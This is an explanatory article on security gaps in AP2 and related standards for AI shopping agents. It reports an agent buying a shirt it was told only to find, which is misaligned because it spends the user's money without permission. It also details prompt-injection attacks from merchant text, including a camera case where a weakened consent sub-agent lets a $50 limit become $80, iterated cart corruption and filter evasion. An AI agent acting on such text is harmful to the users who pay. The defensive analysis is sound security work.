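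AP2 also lets the agent's provider sign with its own key instead of the user's, after the user consents. The provider has to keep that key where the agent can't use it, and merchants have to trust that the provider asked the user.

### Buying the laptop while the user is away

When the user won't be there to approve the cart, the trusted surface signs two open mandates in advance. For the laptop, they might contain these constraints:

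```
Open Checkout Mandate
  allowed_merchants   Laptop Shop
  line_items          1 of LAPTOP-16-BLACK or LAPTOP-16-SILVER

Open Payment Mandate
  amount_range        at most 50000 (USD cents)
  allowed_payees      Laptop Shop
  reference           hash of the open Checkout Mandate
```

Both also contain the agent's public key, so a thief without the matching private key can't use them. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish. The open mandates in its example last an hour, though an agent waiting for a price to drop would need much longer.

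When the agent finds a suitable cart, it signs the closed mandates with its own key. Each closed mandate contains a hash of the open mandate it relies on, so nobody can pair it with a more permissive one. The credential provider receives the open and closed Payment Mandates, and the merchant receives the open and closed Checkout Mandates. Both verify the signatures and hashes as before, then check the purchase against the constraints.

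The merchant checks that each item is on the list of acceptable products and that the cart contains nothing extra. If the warranty appears as a second item, the merchant must reject the cart. The $24 for shipping passes this test if the merchant lists it among the totals instead of the items, so only the amount constraint can stop the charge.

Matching is harder when one product could meet two requirements. Suppose the user wants one laptop sleeve in black or gray and another in black only, and the cart has one of each color. A simple program might count the black sleeve toward the flexible requirement, find no black one left, and wrongly reject the order. AP2 suggests solving this as a maximum flow problem, which finds the largest number of items that can match requirements at the same time. The cart passes if

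$$\text{maximum flow} = \sum_r q_r = \sum_i n_i$$

where *q* is the quantity in each requirement and *n* is the quantity of each product in the cart. For the sleeves, all three values are 2. For the laptop with a warranty, the maximum flow and the required quantity are 1, but the cart has 2 items, so it fails.

This works only if someone can list the acceptable product numbers beforehand. A request for "any good laptop with 16 GB of memory" doesn't provide that list. If a merchant can't tell whether a cart meets the constraints, it can return the error `unresolved_constraint`, which may bring the user back to approve the finished cart.

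### Who checks what

AP2 divides the checks between companies that see different records:

| Role | What it receives | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | The Checkout Mandates, including the cart | The cart's hash, the allowed merchants and the items |
| Credential provider | The Payment Mandates | The amount, payee, card and any budget |
| Payment processor | The payment token, and the cart's hash from the merchant | That the payment belongs to this checkout |

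The credential provider doesn't need to know what the user bought, just as a bank using SET's dual signature didn't. Nor does the merchant need to know the spending limit, which helps if the agent is bargaining. A shop that knew the user would pay $500 might not offer the laptop for $480. (A shop that processes its own payments could find the limit in the Payment Mandates.)

This split leaves a gap in the spending check. The credential provider compares the $500 limit with `payment_amount`, which the agent wrote. It can't compare the limit with the cart's total because it has only the cart's hash. The merchant has the total, but the checkout constraints that AP2 defines don't include a price.

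Suppose the shipping and warranty charges are among the cart's totals, and a confused agent signs the $540 checkout along with a Payment Mandate for $480. Both mandates have the right hash. The credential provider approves $480, and the merchant finds the right laptop in the cart. AP2 requires the processor to verify that the payment credential is "appropriately scoped" to the checkout, but its listed checks don't include comparing the two amounts.

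If the token enforces its amount, the account loses only $480, and a sensible merchant wouldn't ship the laptop for less than the full price. But the agent has signed a $540 checkout, so the merchant might claim the other $60. A limit checker can prevent this by reading the total from `checkout_jwt` and comparing it with both the limit and `payment_amount` before the agent's key signs anything. The checker could run in the ordinary code that AP2 suggests for verifying the closed mandate, after the model requests a signature through a tool and before the key signs.

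Repeat purchases also need a running total, and AP2's budget constraint caps the sum of the new payment and all earlier ones. But if the open mandate allows cards from two credential providers, each provider knows only about the payments it approved, so an agent with a $1,000 budget could spend $1,000 through each. AP2 doesn't specify how the providers would share a total.

For single purchases, AP2 forbids the agent from presenting an open mandate again until it has a receipt showing that the earlier attempt failed. Credential providers and processors may reject overlapping mandates but aren't required to. It's better if they do, because an attacker who controls the agent won't follow the rule.

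### Why the signature must be random

A credential provider could try to guess what was in the cart, as SET's gateway could. For example, it might see a $480 payment to Laptop Shop, which sells only three products at that price.

The company can't just hash a product description, because the hashed text includes the merchant's signature. But it could visit the shop, put each product in a cart and have the merchant sign each cart. Some signature algorithms, such as Ed25519, always produce the same signature from the same key and message. With one of these algorithms, one of the three hashes would match if the rest of the record were identical. The company could even build a table of hashes for the entire catalog in advance, which AP2 calls a rainbow table attack.

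AP2 therefore calls for a non-deterministic signature and gives ECDSA as an example. ECDSA normally uses a new secret random number for each signature, so signing the same cart twice gives two different signatures and two different hashes. The provider would then learn nothing from its three test carts. ECDSA also has a deterministic variant, so a developer needs to check both the algorithm and the variant the software uses.

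A draft of UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* points out that AP2 contradicts itself on deterministic signatures. The main specification rules them out, while the security section allows them if the checkout contains enough random data. UCP gives every checkout a unique session number, so a copied cart would have a different hash even with Ed25519, which would satisfy the security section. AP2's issue 268 tracks a move to that section's version of the rule. For now, the draft defers to AP2 and lists ECDSA as required by version 0.2. At least one third-party AP2 library, listed on Socket, accepts only ECDSA. Choosing the wrong signature could expose what the user bought, but it wouldn't let anyone swap the cart.

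### When the merchant doesn't check

Making the merchant responsible for the item check is reasonable if the agent is the likely attacker, but it's a weak defense against the merchant, who profits from the sale.

Suppose a false claim on the merchant's product page persuades the agent to pick a refurbished laptop. Its product number isn't on the user's list, but the agent signs the checkout anyway. An honest merchant would reject the order, but a dishonest one skips the check and asks for payment. The credential provider sees $480, the right payee and a hash, so it approves. The processor finds that the hashes match, and the user pays for a laptop that the open mandate didn't allow.

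AP2 can expose this afterwards. In a dispute, the person or program examining the records has to:

1. Repeat all the merchant's checks on the Checkout Mandate, including the item constraints.
2. Compute the cart's hash again from `checkout_jwt`.
3. Check that the checkout receipt contains the hash of the closed Checkout Mandate.
4. Verify the Payment Mandate against the cart's hash.
5. Check that the payment receipt contains the hash of the closed Payment Mandate.

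The first step would reveal the unlisted product, and because the merchant signed the cart, it would have a hard time denying that it offered the product. But the credential provider never received the Checkout Mandate, so the examiner would have to get it from the merchant or the shopping agent. The agent's software should therefore keep a copy that the model can't alter.

Suppose instead that the user approves the laptop for $480, and the merchant then adds the warranty but sends the processor the old hash. The processor can't detect the change, although a token for exactly $480 still prevents a $516 charge. The merchant might also ship a refurbished laptop when the cart lists a new one. In that case every check in the dispute succeeds, and the user has to prove what arrived some other way.

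### No constraints, no violations

AP2 is designed on the assumption that preventing prompt injection is infeasible. Its constraints are supposed to keep the worst possible damage "strictly bounded" even when the model chooses badly. This makes sense for a single purchase with a $500 maximum. If the credential provider enforces that constraint, malicious text on a product page might persuade the agent to waste $500 but not $5,000.

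Someone has to set that maximum, and *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* found that only one of the two sample shopping agents that came with version 0.2 does so. The agent for absent users sets a maximum amount and a list of allowed payees. The agent for users who are present creates both mandates without a constraints field. According to the paper, tests in AP2's development kit also show that an empty list of constraints produces no violations.

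AP2 doesn't need constraints when the user is present, because the user approves the finished cart and can reject a $540 total. This makes the missing field less serious, but the protection depends on the user's attention because the software has no limit of its own to enforce.

An empty list in an open mandate is much more serious. The specification makes the `constraints` field optional, so a user can sign an open mandate with no constraints. The agent can then sign for any cart at any price until the mandate expires, and every check can succeed. A misspelled spending limit blocks the purchase, because verification must fail if the verifier doesn't recognize a constraint, but omitting the limit allows any amount.

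Developers can fix this by making the trusted surface refuse to sign any open mandate that lacks a maximum amount or a list of payees. The credential provider should apply the same rule, in case the trusted surface has a bug. Determining how well constraints work once someone sets them requires experiments.

### UCP puts one signature inside another

The April 2026 version of UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* sets out how a shop and an agent's platform exchange these records. The merchant removes the `ap2` field from the checkout, puts the rest into RFC 8785's canonical form, signs it, and places the signature in `ap2.merchant_authorization`. The user's mandate then includes the whole checkout with that signature. Leaving out the headers,

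$$s = \mathrm{Sign}_{M}(C), \qquad \text{mandate} = \mathrm{Sign}_{U}(C, s)$$

where C is the canonical checkout, M is the merchant and U is the user or the platform signing for the user.

The merchant's signature shows that the shop offered the laptop at $480, and the outer signature shows that the user's side accepted. When the mandate comes back, the merchant first verifies the outer signature and then its own. It also compares the session number, totals and items with the current cart. If the warranty has raised the total to $516, the terms don't match and the order can't go ahead.

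That comparison covers only part of the checkout. A merchant could replace the link to its terms of service without changing the session number, totals or items. AP2's hash check would catch the new link because the hash covers the full record. Neither check would catch a change to the wording if the link stayed the same, as with the café chain's conditions of sale.

UCP uses canonical JSON because mandates may pass through several companies' systems, each of which may rewrite the data, and someone may need to verify them months later. UCP sends the merchant's signature separately from the checkout text. A program can rebuild the single string that AP2 hashes by canonicalizing the checkout, encoding it and inserting it between the header and the signature.

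Once both sides have agreed to use the extension, neither may go back to an unprotected checkout. The call described at the beginning, with only `checkout_abc123` and payment details, would then get the error `mandate_required`. Without the extension, UCP's checkout still allows that call.

### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent to let a bank trace a purchase back to the cardholder's instructions. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, March 2026) described it as linking identity, intent and action in one record. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, draft 0.1, uses layered signed credentials to show that an agent stayed within the authority its user gave it.

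For the laptop, the chain would start with the card issuer, which signs a credential linking the user to the card. The credential lasts about a year, according to the website Legal Context Protocol. Next, the user signs an instruction to buy a laptop for up to $500. The last link is the record of the agent's dealings with the shop and the resulting $480 purchase. If the user later complains, the bank can check whether the purchase followed the instruction.

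No single participant sees all of this record, according to a short page from the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for passkeys. A shop could verify the user's authorization without seeing details meant for the bank.

AP2 and Verifiable Intent overlap, because AP2's mandates are already signed evidence. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 defines how intent is created and shared, while Verifiable Intent defines how it is proven. He expects banks and networks to use the evidence when they decide whether to authorize a payment. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* instead classifies Verifiable Intent as proof for use after the transaction. The evidence could serve either purpose. A bank can stop an overspend by checking the $500 limit before it approves the charge, but if it waits for a complaint, the record can only help settle who pays.

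### Standards work and missing evidence

Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance on the day it released version 0.2, and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent. The Alliance's payments working group is now developing both, and a new group is working on how users can safely delegate actions to agents, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*. The donation gives other companies a say in AP2's future. Nawrocki (2026) points out in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it also helps Google stay deeply involved in the field.

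It's hard to tell how many real purchases use any of this. Mastercard's announcement includes supportive statements from Adyen, Fiserv, IBM and others, but no transaction figures. Mastercard promised to add Verifiable Intent to its own agent payment service in the following months. AP2's sample agents use mock payment providers, so they don't move real money. AP2's method for chaining open and closed mandates comes from one author's individual draft, not a finished standard.

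In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop has a valid order, the payment service has a valid charge, and only the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. Each record can be accurate without linking the charge to the user's request.

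AP2 would help here if the shop required a mandate, because a user who only wanted a search wouldn't have signed one. But if the agent misunderstood the request and the user approved the wrong constraints without reading them carefully, the records would show a valid purchase. Version 0.2 has no standard field for the user's original words. Luitel recommends keeping them alongside the structured limits so an investigator can compare the two.

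The records also don't cover what happens after the sale. *Cedulon* (2026), an individual proposal for an internet standard, would add evidence of which spending policy applied, which offer the agent accepted and what the seller delivered. Its delivery check works on digital goods, whose bytes a buyer can hash. A laptop can't be hashed, so the parties would still need photographs, an inspection or a serial number.

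Luitel notes that AP2 also doesn't specify who bears a loss, how long companies must keep their records or how anyone can retrieve them. If the user discovers after six months that the laptop was refurbished, the bank may still have the Payment Mandate with the cart's hash. But if the merchant and the agent's provider have both deleted the checkout record, nobody can tell from the hash what was in the cart.

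## August 2026: values the signatures do not cover

AP2's checks compare a purchase with the constraints the user signed, so they can't detect a constraint that was wrong from the start. The shopping agent writes the constraints, and the specification doesn't cover how it works out what the user wants. If the agent turns "no more than $50" into anything other than a maximum of 5000 cents, the protocol relies on the user to notice the error on the screen.

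*Beyond the Mandate*, a security analysis of AP2 version 0.2 by researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev and Intuit, examines this gap. The researchers assume that the cryptography works and that every company follows AP2's rules for signatures and hashes. Most of the attacks that matter for a spending limit therefore change the data before anyone signs it, or use data that no signature covers.

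### 48 threats, eight rated High

The researchers divided a purchase into five phases, from setting up keys to storing the records afterwards. Because AP2 leaves much of the software design to developers, the researchers also defined five architectures. In the simplest, one shopping agent talks to one merchant agent. The second gives each side its own tool server, a program that offers an agent functions such as price quotes. The third splits each agent into several sub-agents, the fourth puts a marketplace in front of many merchants, and in the fifth both sides share a tool server. The architecture affects how far an attack can spread, since a compromised tool server misleads only one side if each has its own but can mislead both if they share it.

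For each architecture, the researchers worked out who could attack, through which part of the system, with what access and for what purpose. This gave them 48 threats, which they scored as follows:

$$\text{score} = 0.97 \times \frac{\text{CVSS} + \text{AARS}}{2}$$

CVSS is a standard rating of a software flaw's severity, from 0 to 10. AARS adds up ten factors that can make a flaw worse in an AI agent, such as autonomy and tool use. The factor of 0.97 is a small discount because the attacks had working demonstrations but no known real-world cases. Eight threats scored at least 7.0 in one or more architectures, which counts as High:

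| Threat | What happens | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| T-1 | Hostile text reaches the agent before it writes a mandate | Camera |
| T-4 | An attacker manipulates data passing through a tool | Camera |
| T-23 | A software release weakens a sub-agent's instructions | Camera |
| T-29 | A request goes to the wrong tool server | Shared tools |
| T-15 | A shared service can't tell which role is calling it | Shared tools |
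| T-42 | A payment platform mixes up different merchants' data | Shared storage |
| T-27 | A look-alike address leads to an older version of AP2 | Downgrade |
| T-34 | The agent supplies false risk information | Risk data |

The formula gives higher scores to threats that depend on how agents behave. Hostile text before signing has a CVSS rating of 8.3 and an AARS of 6.5, so it scores 7.2. Using the same mandate twice has a higher CVSS rating, 8.9, but an AARS of only 4.0 in the simplest architecture, so it scores 6.3 and is left off the list. A threat's absence from the table is therefore weak evidence that someone building a limit checker can ignore it.

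These scores are expert ratings. One person assigned them, and eight others then rated a sample of 25 threats. Their answers led to the same severity band in 111 of 120 cases, so people who use this formula mostly agree. Their agreement doesn't show that the formula predicts which attacks will cause the most harm.

The researchers also checked whether the list was complete by giving a description of AP2 to STRIDE-GPT, a program that uses a language model to list security threats. Its 124 threat descriptions covered 32 of the 48 threats at least partly and added no new ones. Two outside reviewers judged the other 16 valid and distinct. But the researchers and the program worked from the same description of AP2, so both could have missed threats that it doesn't reveal.

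The five demonstrations are stronger evidence than the scores. No complete public AP2 deployment existed, and Google's code covered only part of the protocol, so the researchers built a testbed with all five architectures and carried out the attacks there. This shows that the attacks can work in software like theirs, but not how often they would succeed. Real deployments may have protections that the testbed lacked, and the tests didn't include the card networks and banks that might block a suspicious payment.

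### How a valid signature can cover the wrong terms

Four of the 48 threats directly affect what a limit checker reads or what the user signs. Only the first, T-4, is rated High.

In T-4, *tool argument manipulation*, an attacker tampers with the values an agent exchanges with its tools. For example, a merchant's quote tool could return a maximum price that the agent's software copies into the user's spending constraint. This resembles the wrong-source failure in the laptop purchase, except that the bad number ends up in the spending limit instead of the price.

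T-7 is a summary that differs from the signed fields. The screen might show "up to $500" while the mandate contains a maximum of 80000 cents ($800). AP2's sample request for the $150 rabbit allows this mismatch.

T-8 is harder to spot because it uses a privacy feature. An AP2 mandate can contain a hash in place of a value, with random data mixed in so that nobody can guess the value. The agent later reveals to each recipient only the values that recipient needs. AP2's *Payment Mandate* specification allows this for each entry in the list of permitted payees. A compromised agent could prepare a list with two hashes, one for Laptop Shop and one for a fraudulent shop, and reveal only Laptop Shop to the trusted surface. If the trusted surface ignored the other hash, the user would approve one shop while signing for two. The agent could then reveal the fraudulent shop to the credential provider,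 whose check would succeed.

To prevent this, the trusted surface can refuse to sign any hash from the agent unless it has seen the hashed value. It can still add its own dummy hashes to hide how many entries a list has, as AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* permits.

In T-32, the cart or the constraints change after the user reviews them but before the signature. For example, a user reviews a laptop at $480, and a compromised agent replaces the checkout record with one for $540 just before the device signs. If the software computes the checkout hash from the replacement, the hash offers no protection, because the merchant's latest cart also lists $540 and all the hashes match. A hash closes this time-of-check to time-of-use gap only if the software computes it before the user starts reading.

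### A $50 camera for $80

Debi and colleagues had shown that text from a merchant can change which product an agent recommends. In the camera demonstration, it helps to change the spending limit:

1. A user asks for one camera costing no more than $50 and wants the agent to buy it while they are away. A consent sub-agent compares the proposed mandates with the request. It is supposed to raise an alarm if the amount is over the limit or if a restriction the user asked for is missing.
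2. A software release changes that sub-agent's prompt. It now accepts such differences if the circumstances seem to justify them. The merchant doesn't have to cause this change and can simply take advantage of it.
3. The merchant's catalog claims that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "authorization headroom" and that checkout will determine the payee.
4. The merchant's quote tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and no payee. The agent's software copies the range into the open Payment Mandate and, with no payee to copy, leaves out the payee restriction.
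5. The consent sub-agent accepts the merchant's explanation and raises no alarm.
6. The trusted surface shows an expected price of $50, an $80 ceiling and an unrestricted payee, and describes the last two as checkout headroom. The user approves.
7. The merchant signs a checkout for the same camera at $80, and the agent signs the closed mandates.

The user has now signed these payment terms:

```
amount_range     min 5000, max 8000 (USD cents)
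allowed_payees   absent
```

Everything after that goes smoothly:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Signature on the open mandates | Valid |
| Merchant's signature on the checkout | Valid |
| Hash in both closed mandates | Matches the $80 checkout |
| Amount | $80 is within the range |
| Payee | No restriction to check |

The user pays $30 more than the original limit. The mandate also wrongly sets that limit as the minimum the agent may pay, so if the merchant cut the price to $45, the credential provider would have to reject the payment.

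A limit checker could fail here even if it does everything described so far. Suppose it verifies the merchant's signature, reads the $80 total from the cart and requires the agent to sign the hash of that cart. If it takes its limit from the signed mandate, it compares $80 with $80 and approves. The hash binding works, but the attack changed the limit from $50 to $80 before the user signed the mandate. A checker that had received the $50 limit directly from the user would have rejected the purchase.

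The user saw the $80 ceiling and agreed to it, and a careful reader would probably have stopped the purchase. But the screen presented the extra $30 as a technical allowance, and the sub-agent responsible for warning the user did not do so. The demonstration doesn't show how many real shoppers would agree to the ceiling.

It also weakens AP2's claim that constraints keep the damage "strictly bounded". The loss is capped at $80, but the merchant helped choose that cap. A merchant could try the same trick with $800, although the user would be much more likely to notice.

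### Merchants can quote prices but not raise limits

The camera attack needs all three of its weaknesses, so fixing any one would stop it. The researchers propose a remedy for each.

The first is to move the consent rule out of the sub-agent's prompt and into ordinary, versioned code, so that a new prompt can't change when the software has to ask the user. The researchers also want developers to record every change to a sub-agent's prompt, thresholds and tools, and want the shopping agent to reject any prompt that isn't part of an approved release.

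The second remedy is to label catalog text and tool results with their source and treat them only as information about the purchase. A merchant may state a price or a fee, but nothing it states can justify raising the user's ceiling or removing a restriction. If the camera costs $50 and shipping is $8, the agent can report a total of $58, but it needs the user's permission to spend the extra $8. This will sometimes interrupt an honest sale, since taxes and shipping often push the total over a round-number ceiling. That seems worth it, because otherwise a merchant could raise the ceiling just by giving a reason.

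The third remedy applies to the quote tool and the trusted surface. Developers fix the format of the tool's results in advance, and ordinary code converts the results into constraints. Before signing, the trusted surface shows the exact maximum and a clear notice if there is no payee restriction. It rejects a maximum above the user's limit, and it rejects a missing payee restriction unless the user explicitly agreed to that. The limit must not come from the agent, which could supply $80 and make the comparison succeed again. The simplest solution is for the user to type $50 into the trusted surface.

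The researchers also want the trusted surface to sign only the bytes it rendered. It would take the mandate's bytes, build the screen from them, keep that copy unchanged while the user reads, and sign the same copy. This applies the principle "what you see is what you sign" to an agent's spending limit. It would prevent a misleading summary (T-7) and a late change (T-32) if the trusted surface works properly. It wouldn't have stopped the camera attack alone, because the screen and the mandate both listed $80.

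### Risk information that nobody signed

Like the spending limit check, a payment company's risk check can rely on the agent's own report. Payment companies estimate the risk of each transaction and may ask for extra proof of identity, such as a one-time code, when a payment looks suspicious. AP2's `risk_data` field carries information to help with this decision.

In the demonstration, a fraudster with a stolen card runs their own shopping agent. The agent supplies false risk information, and the credential provider and payment processor accept it without checking its source, so they skip the identity check that could have stopped the fraud. This is the same mistake as comparing a spending limit with a price reported by the model.

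The documentation and the code seem inconsistent about this field. AP2 defines it as an optional part of the Payment Mandate, containing information collected by the trusted surface. But according to *Beyond the Mandate*, Google's reference code lets the shopping agent fill it in and send it with the mandate as a field that can still change.

Putting the field inside the signed mandate would prevent later changes but would not correct a false value. Under the proposed remedy, verifiers therefore reject the information unless it comes from an authorized source and is either inside the signed mandate or in a separate signed statement that the mandate refers to. The source requirement matters most against this fraudster, who could easily sign false information with their own key.

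The other demonstrated attacks also exploit misplaced trust. In the downgrade attack, the shopping agent accepts an address that differs from the official one by a single character and ends up using AP2 version 0.1, which lacks the protections added in version 0.2. Every later signature check can still succeed. The remedy is for the agent to require an exact match and abandon the purchase otherwise.

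In the shared-tools attack, a competing merchant runs a tool with almost the same name as the genuine quote tool. Some requests reach it and reveal details of live transactions. The competitor uses these details to call functions reserved for the credential provider, which accepts the calls because they arrive over a legitimate connection. In the shared-storage attack, a payment platform stores approvals for many merchants without recording which merchant each one belongs to, so one merchant can obtain a payment token belonging to another's customer. The remedies are to tie each tool name to one server, require callers to prove their role, and label stored approvals by merchant.

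### A scanner for finding these flaws

The researchers built a scanner that identifies the threats that apply to an AP2 program and then checks for them in three ways. First, it examines the source code and settings. Second, it uses a language model to compare the data formats of the agent, merchant, credential provider and payment processor, and flags cases where one role signs, verifies or executes something different from the others. For example, it might flag a limit that the agent writes in dollars but the credential provider reads as cents. Third, it runs simulated attacks on a test copy.

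The researchers tested the scanner on their own testbed, using GPT-5.5 for the two parts that need a language model. They ran every configuration five times. With all three parts switched on, it found these shares of the known flaws:

| Architecture | Flaws found | Recall | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agents without tool servers | Not tested | | |
| Separate tool servers | 4 of 5 | 80% | Hostile text in a tool's description (T-2) |
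| Several sub-agents | 3 of 5 | 60% | Hostile text before signing (T-1), and valid steps that together exceed the user's request (T-9) |
| Marketplace | 1 of 2 | 50% | Instructions that fade or drift during a long conversation (T-3) |
| Shared tool server | 6 of 6 | 100% | None |

Overall, the scanner found 14 of the 18 flaws. Its 50% rate in the marketplace doesn't mean much, because there were only two flaws there. All four misses belong to the group of threats that the researchers call *semantic manipulation*, in which a mandate ends up meaning something the user didn't intend. A signature can't reveal this kind of problem either. The scanner found five of the nine flaws of this kind and all nine of the others.

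Comparing the roles found three flaws that no other method found. But it never found T-8, where the display and the verifier get different values, even though that seems like the kind of flaw it was designed to catch. The source code check found both T-8 and T-4 in every run. The test didn't include T-7 or T-32, so there is no evidence on whether the scanner would detect a misleading summary or a last-second change to the cart.

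The recall figures also leave out false alarms, and the researchers say that realistic error rates will have to come from public deployments. The scanner was not tested on software that, like the camera's, combines sub-agents with separate tool servers. It missed the hostile catalog text in the sub-agent test but found the manipulated tool data in the tool-server test. If it did the same on the camera software, it would find one of the three weaknesses, and fixing that one would be enough to stop the attack.

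## September 2026: comparing the cart with the listing the user saw

Signatures don't show whether a cart matches the user's request, but software can compare the cart with the products the shop displayed. Louck, Dvir and Stulman test this idea in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*. They put manipulative text into product descriptions, counted how often AP2's sample shopping agent assembled a corrupted cart, and built a set of checks called A-VIP to detect such carts. In 28 of 50 trials (56%), the agent assembled a corrupted cart that had valid signatures.

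### How merchant text corrupted the carts

The researchers ran Google's unmodified sample code for AP2 version 0.2. They used the shopping agent for users who are present, with its default model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. This agent sets no spending or payee constraints. In their scenario, a dishonest merchant writes its own product descriptions and signs its own carts, but does not control the user's request, the wallet or the model.

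The merchant's text aimed for one of five effects:

- ranking the merchant's product higher
- ranking a competitor's product lower
- adding an item the user hadn't requested
- raising a price
- sending the payment to a different payee

The earlier Branded Whisper test with basketball shoes had covered only the ranking.

The researchers ran three rounds of 50 scenarios, rewriting the attack text between rounds but keeping the same model and scoring. The attack's success rate rose from 14% to 34% and then to 56% (95% interval 42.3% to 68.8%). The 56% therefore applies to a merchant who has already practised on this model. This is realistic because merchants can edit their product pages as often as they like, but a merchant's first attempt would probably succeed much less often.

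A short program scored the signed carts, and the paper describes its rule in two ways. Under the first, an attack succeeds if the cart contains an item the shop didn't display, a changed price, or a total that doesn't equal the sum of its lines. By that rule, all 28 carts differed from the display. The second also counts any cart that contains the attacker's product or the wrong brand, so a cart with the attacker's product at its displayed price counts even though it matches the listing. If the program used the second rule, comparing carts with listings would catch fewer than 28 of them.

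No human shoppers took part in the trials. Some shoppers would probably have noticed an extra item or a higher price in the finished cart and refused the purchase.

Merchant text could also make the agent request another user's payment methods from the wallet. After three rounds of rewriting, this worked in 45 of 50 trials. The sample wallet looks up whatever email address the agent supplies. Google accepted the researchers' report of this flaw as a bug of moderate severity. A-VIP removes the address from the call, and the wallet finds the account from the user's login instead. The wallet then issues a single-use token that names the merchant and contains the cart's hash. When the merchant redeems the token, the wallet hashes the cart again and rejects the token if the hashes differ.

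### Display binding, step by step

A-VIP's main check on the cart is *display binding*, which compares the cart with a saved record of the listing:

1. When a shop's products appear, the shopping agent records each product's identifier, unit price and currency, along with the merchant that listed it.
2. When the signed cart arrives, software looks up each line in that record. It rejects the cart if the shop didn't display the item or displayed it at a different price.
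3. It rejects any quantity larger than the user's signed request allows.
4. It checks that the currency is the one the shop displayed.
5. It adds up the lines and rejects the cart if the total is different.

For every line *i* of the cart, the software requires

$$(id_i,\ p_i,\ c) \in S, \qquad q_i \le Q_i, \qquad T = \sum_i p_i q_i$$

where S is the saved record, *id* is the product, *p* is its unit price, *c* is the currency, *q* is the quantity in the cart, Q is the quantity the user allowed, and T is the cart's total.

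The quantity limit has to come from the user's request, because a merchant could write any number into its product description. The price comes from the saved record, so a merchant gains nothing by editing its listing after the agent has read it.

A separate payee check requires the money to go to the merchant that displayed the product. On a marketplace, that means the storefront where the item appeared. Unlike AP2's list of allowed payees, this check works even if the user never named a shop. It stops a third party from diverting the payment, but it doesn't stop a dishonest shop from collecting money for its own product.

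The cart can list shipping, tax and discounts as separate lines if the shop displayed them or the user's request authorized them. If the shop listed $24 for delivery next to the $480 laptop, a cart for $504 would pass display binding but would then fail the $500 limit.

These checks need only lookups and arithmetic and took a median of 0.04 milliseconds per cart. They don't use the product description, so rewording it doesn't help the attacker. A-VIP also includes a text filter as a backup. When two language models rewrote the attack text and were given the filter's verdict after each attempt, 79% of the cart attacks got past the filter. In a small stress test, it also blocked 6 of 50 harmless texts.

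Louck and colleagues describe the user's request as a signed intent mandate, but version 0.2 dropped that mandate, and a user who is present signs nothing until the cart is finished. A developer would therefore have to save the requested quantity elsewhere before the agent starts shopping, ideally by copying it directly from the user's input.

### A warranty that leaves the total unchanged

Suppose the shop displays only a laptop at $480, and the user asks for one. The merchant then signs this cart:

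```
LAPTOP-16-BLACK    1 x $480
WARRANTY-TRIAL     1 x   $0
total                  $480
```

The trial turns into a $9 monthly subscription after 30 days. The user's limit is $500, and the checks come out as follows:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Spending limit | Passes, because $480 is below $500 |
| Payee | Passes, because the shop that displayed the laptop gets the money |
| Laptop line | Passes, because the product and price match the listing |
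| Currency and sum | Pass |
| Warranty line | Fails, because the shop never displayed it |

A checker that read only the total would have approved this cart, even if it took the total from the merchant's signed record and made the agent sign the right hash.

The merchant could also split the price, charging $444 for the laptop and $36 for a warranty. The total would still be $480, but a buyer who returned the laptop might get back only $444. Display binding rejects the laptop line because its price doesn't match the listing, and the warranty line because it wasn't in the listing.

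### What AP2's own constraints catch

Unlike the agent in the main experiment, AP2's sample agent for absent users does set a maximum amount and a list of allowed payees. To find out how much those constraints help, the researchers took successful attacks from another experiment, which used false facts instead of instructions on 27 versions of various companies' models. They then ran AP2's own evaluation code on the results, without repeating the purchases:

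| What the attack did | Successful attacks | Result with AP2's constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Redirected the payment | 634 | The payee list rejected all of them |
| Raised the price | 534 | The maximum amount rejected all of them |
| Added an item at the same total | 597 | The maximum amount accepted all of them |
| Switched to a promoted product | 567 | A tight maximum rejected all of them |

The add-ons passed because AP2's amount rule checks only whether the payment's amount and currency are within the approved range, and its payee rule checks only whether the payee is on the approved list. Neither rule examines the lines of the cart, so a $480 payment for a laptop and a $480 payment for a laptop and a warranty trial get the same result.

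The perfect score against raised prices came from an easy test. All 534 carts charged $401.35 for a product displayed at $349, and the researchers set the maximum at the requested price, so any working comparison would reject them. Real users often set a maximum above the listed price. With a $500 maximum, a merchant could raise the price of the $480 laptop to $499 without exceeding the limit. Display binding would reject the $499 charge because it differs from the listed price.

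AP2's constraint on the items in a cart should stop the warranty trial, but the researchers didn't test it. The constraint contains no prices, so it wouldn't detect the laptop's price going up to $499. The merchant is also responsible for applying it, and in this attack the merchant added the warranty.

### A false claim about stock

Comparing the cart with the listing can't detect a bad choice between two listed products. Suppose the shop lists one suitable laptop at $420 and another at $480. Its product text falsely describes the cheaper one as discontinued and the other as its replacement. The agent relies on this and picks the $480 laptop. The product, price, payee, currency and sum all match the record, so the cart passes the checks, and the user pays $60 more than necessary.

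The researchers call this attack Selection Whisper. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the successor to the sample agent's default model, recommended the more expensive product in 73.3% of 90 scenarios (interval 63.4% to 81.4%). The structural checks rejected none of the 68 carts tested from successful attacks on two models.

The reported interval for that rejection rate is 0% to 5.3%, but the result was certain in advance. By definition, this attack leaves a cart that matches the listing, and display binding accepts every such cart. A stricter comparison wouldn't catch the attack either, because the false statement is about the laptop that isn't in the cart.

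### Asking the user before spending more

The only clue with the more expensive laptop is its price, so A-VIP adds a confirmation rule for requests with no spending limit. The software finds the cheapest product in the catalog that meets the user's stated requirements. If the one in the cart costs more, the user has to confirm the purchase. In the laptop example, the user would see that a $420 model also seemed to fit and could ask why the agent had passed it over.

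The rule asked for confirmation on all 68 carts (interval 94.6% to 100%). That follows from the set-up, because every promoted product cost more than the cheapest match. To measure the cost to honest purchases, the researchers used 24 requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice:

| Type of request | Requests | Unnecessary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No stated budget | 16 | 16 |
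| Stated budget | 8 | 0 |

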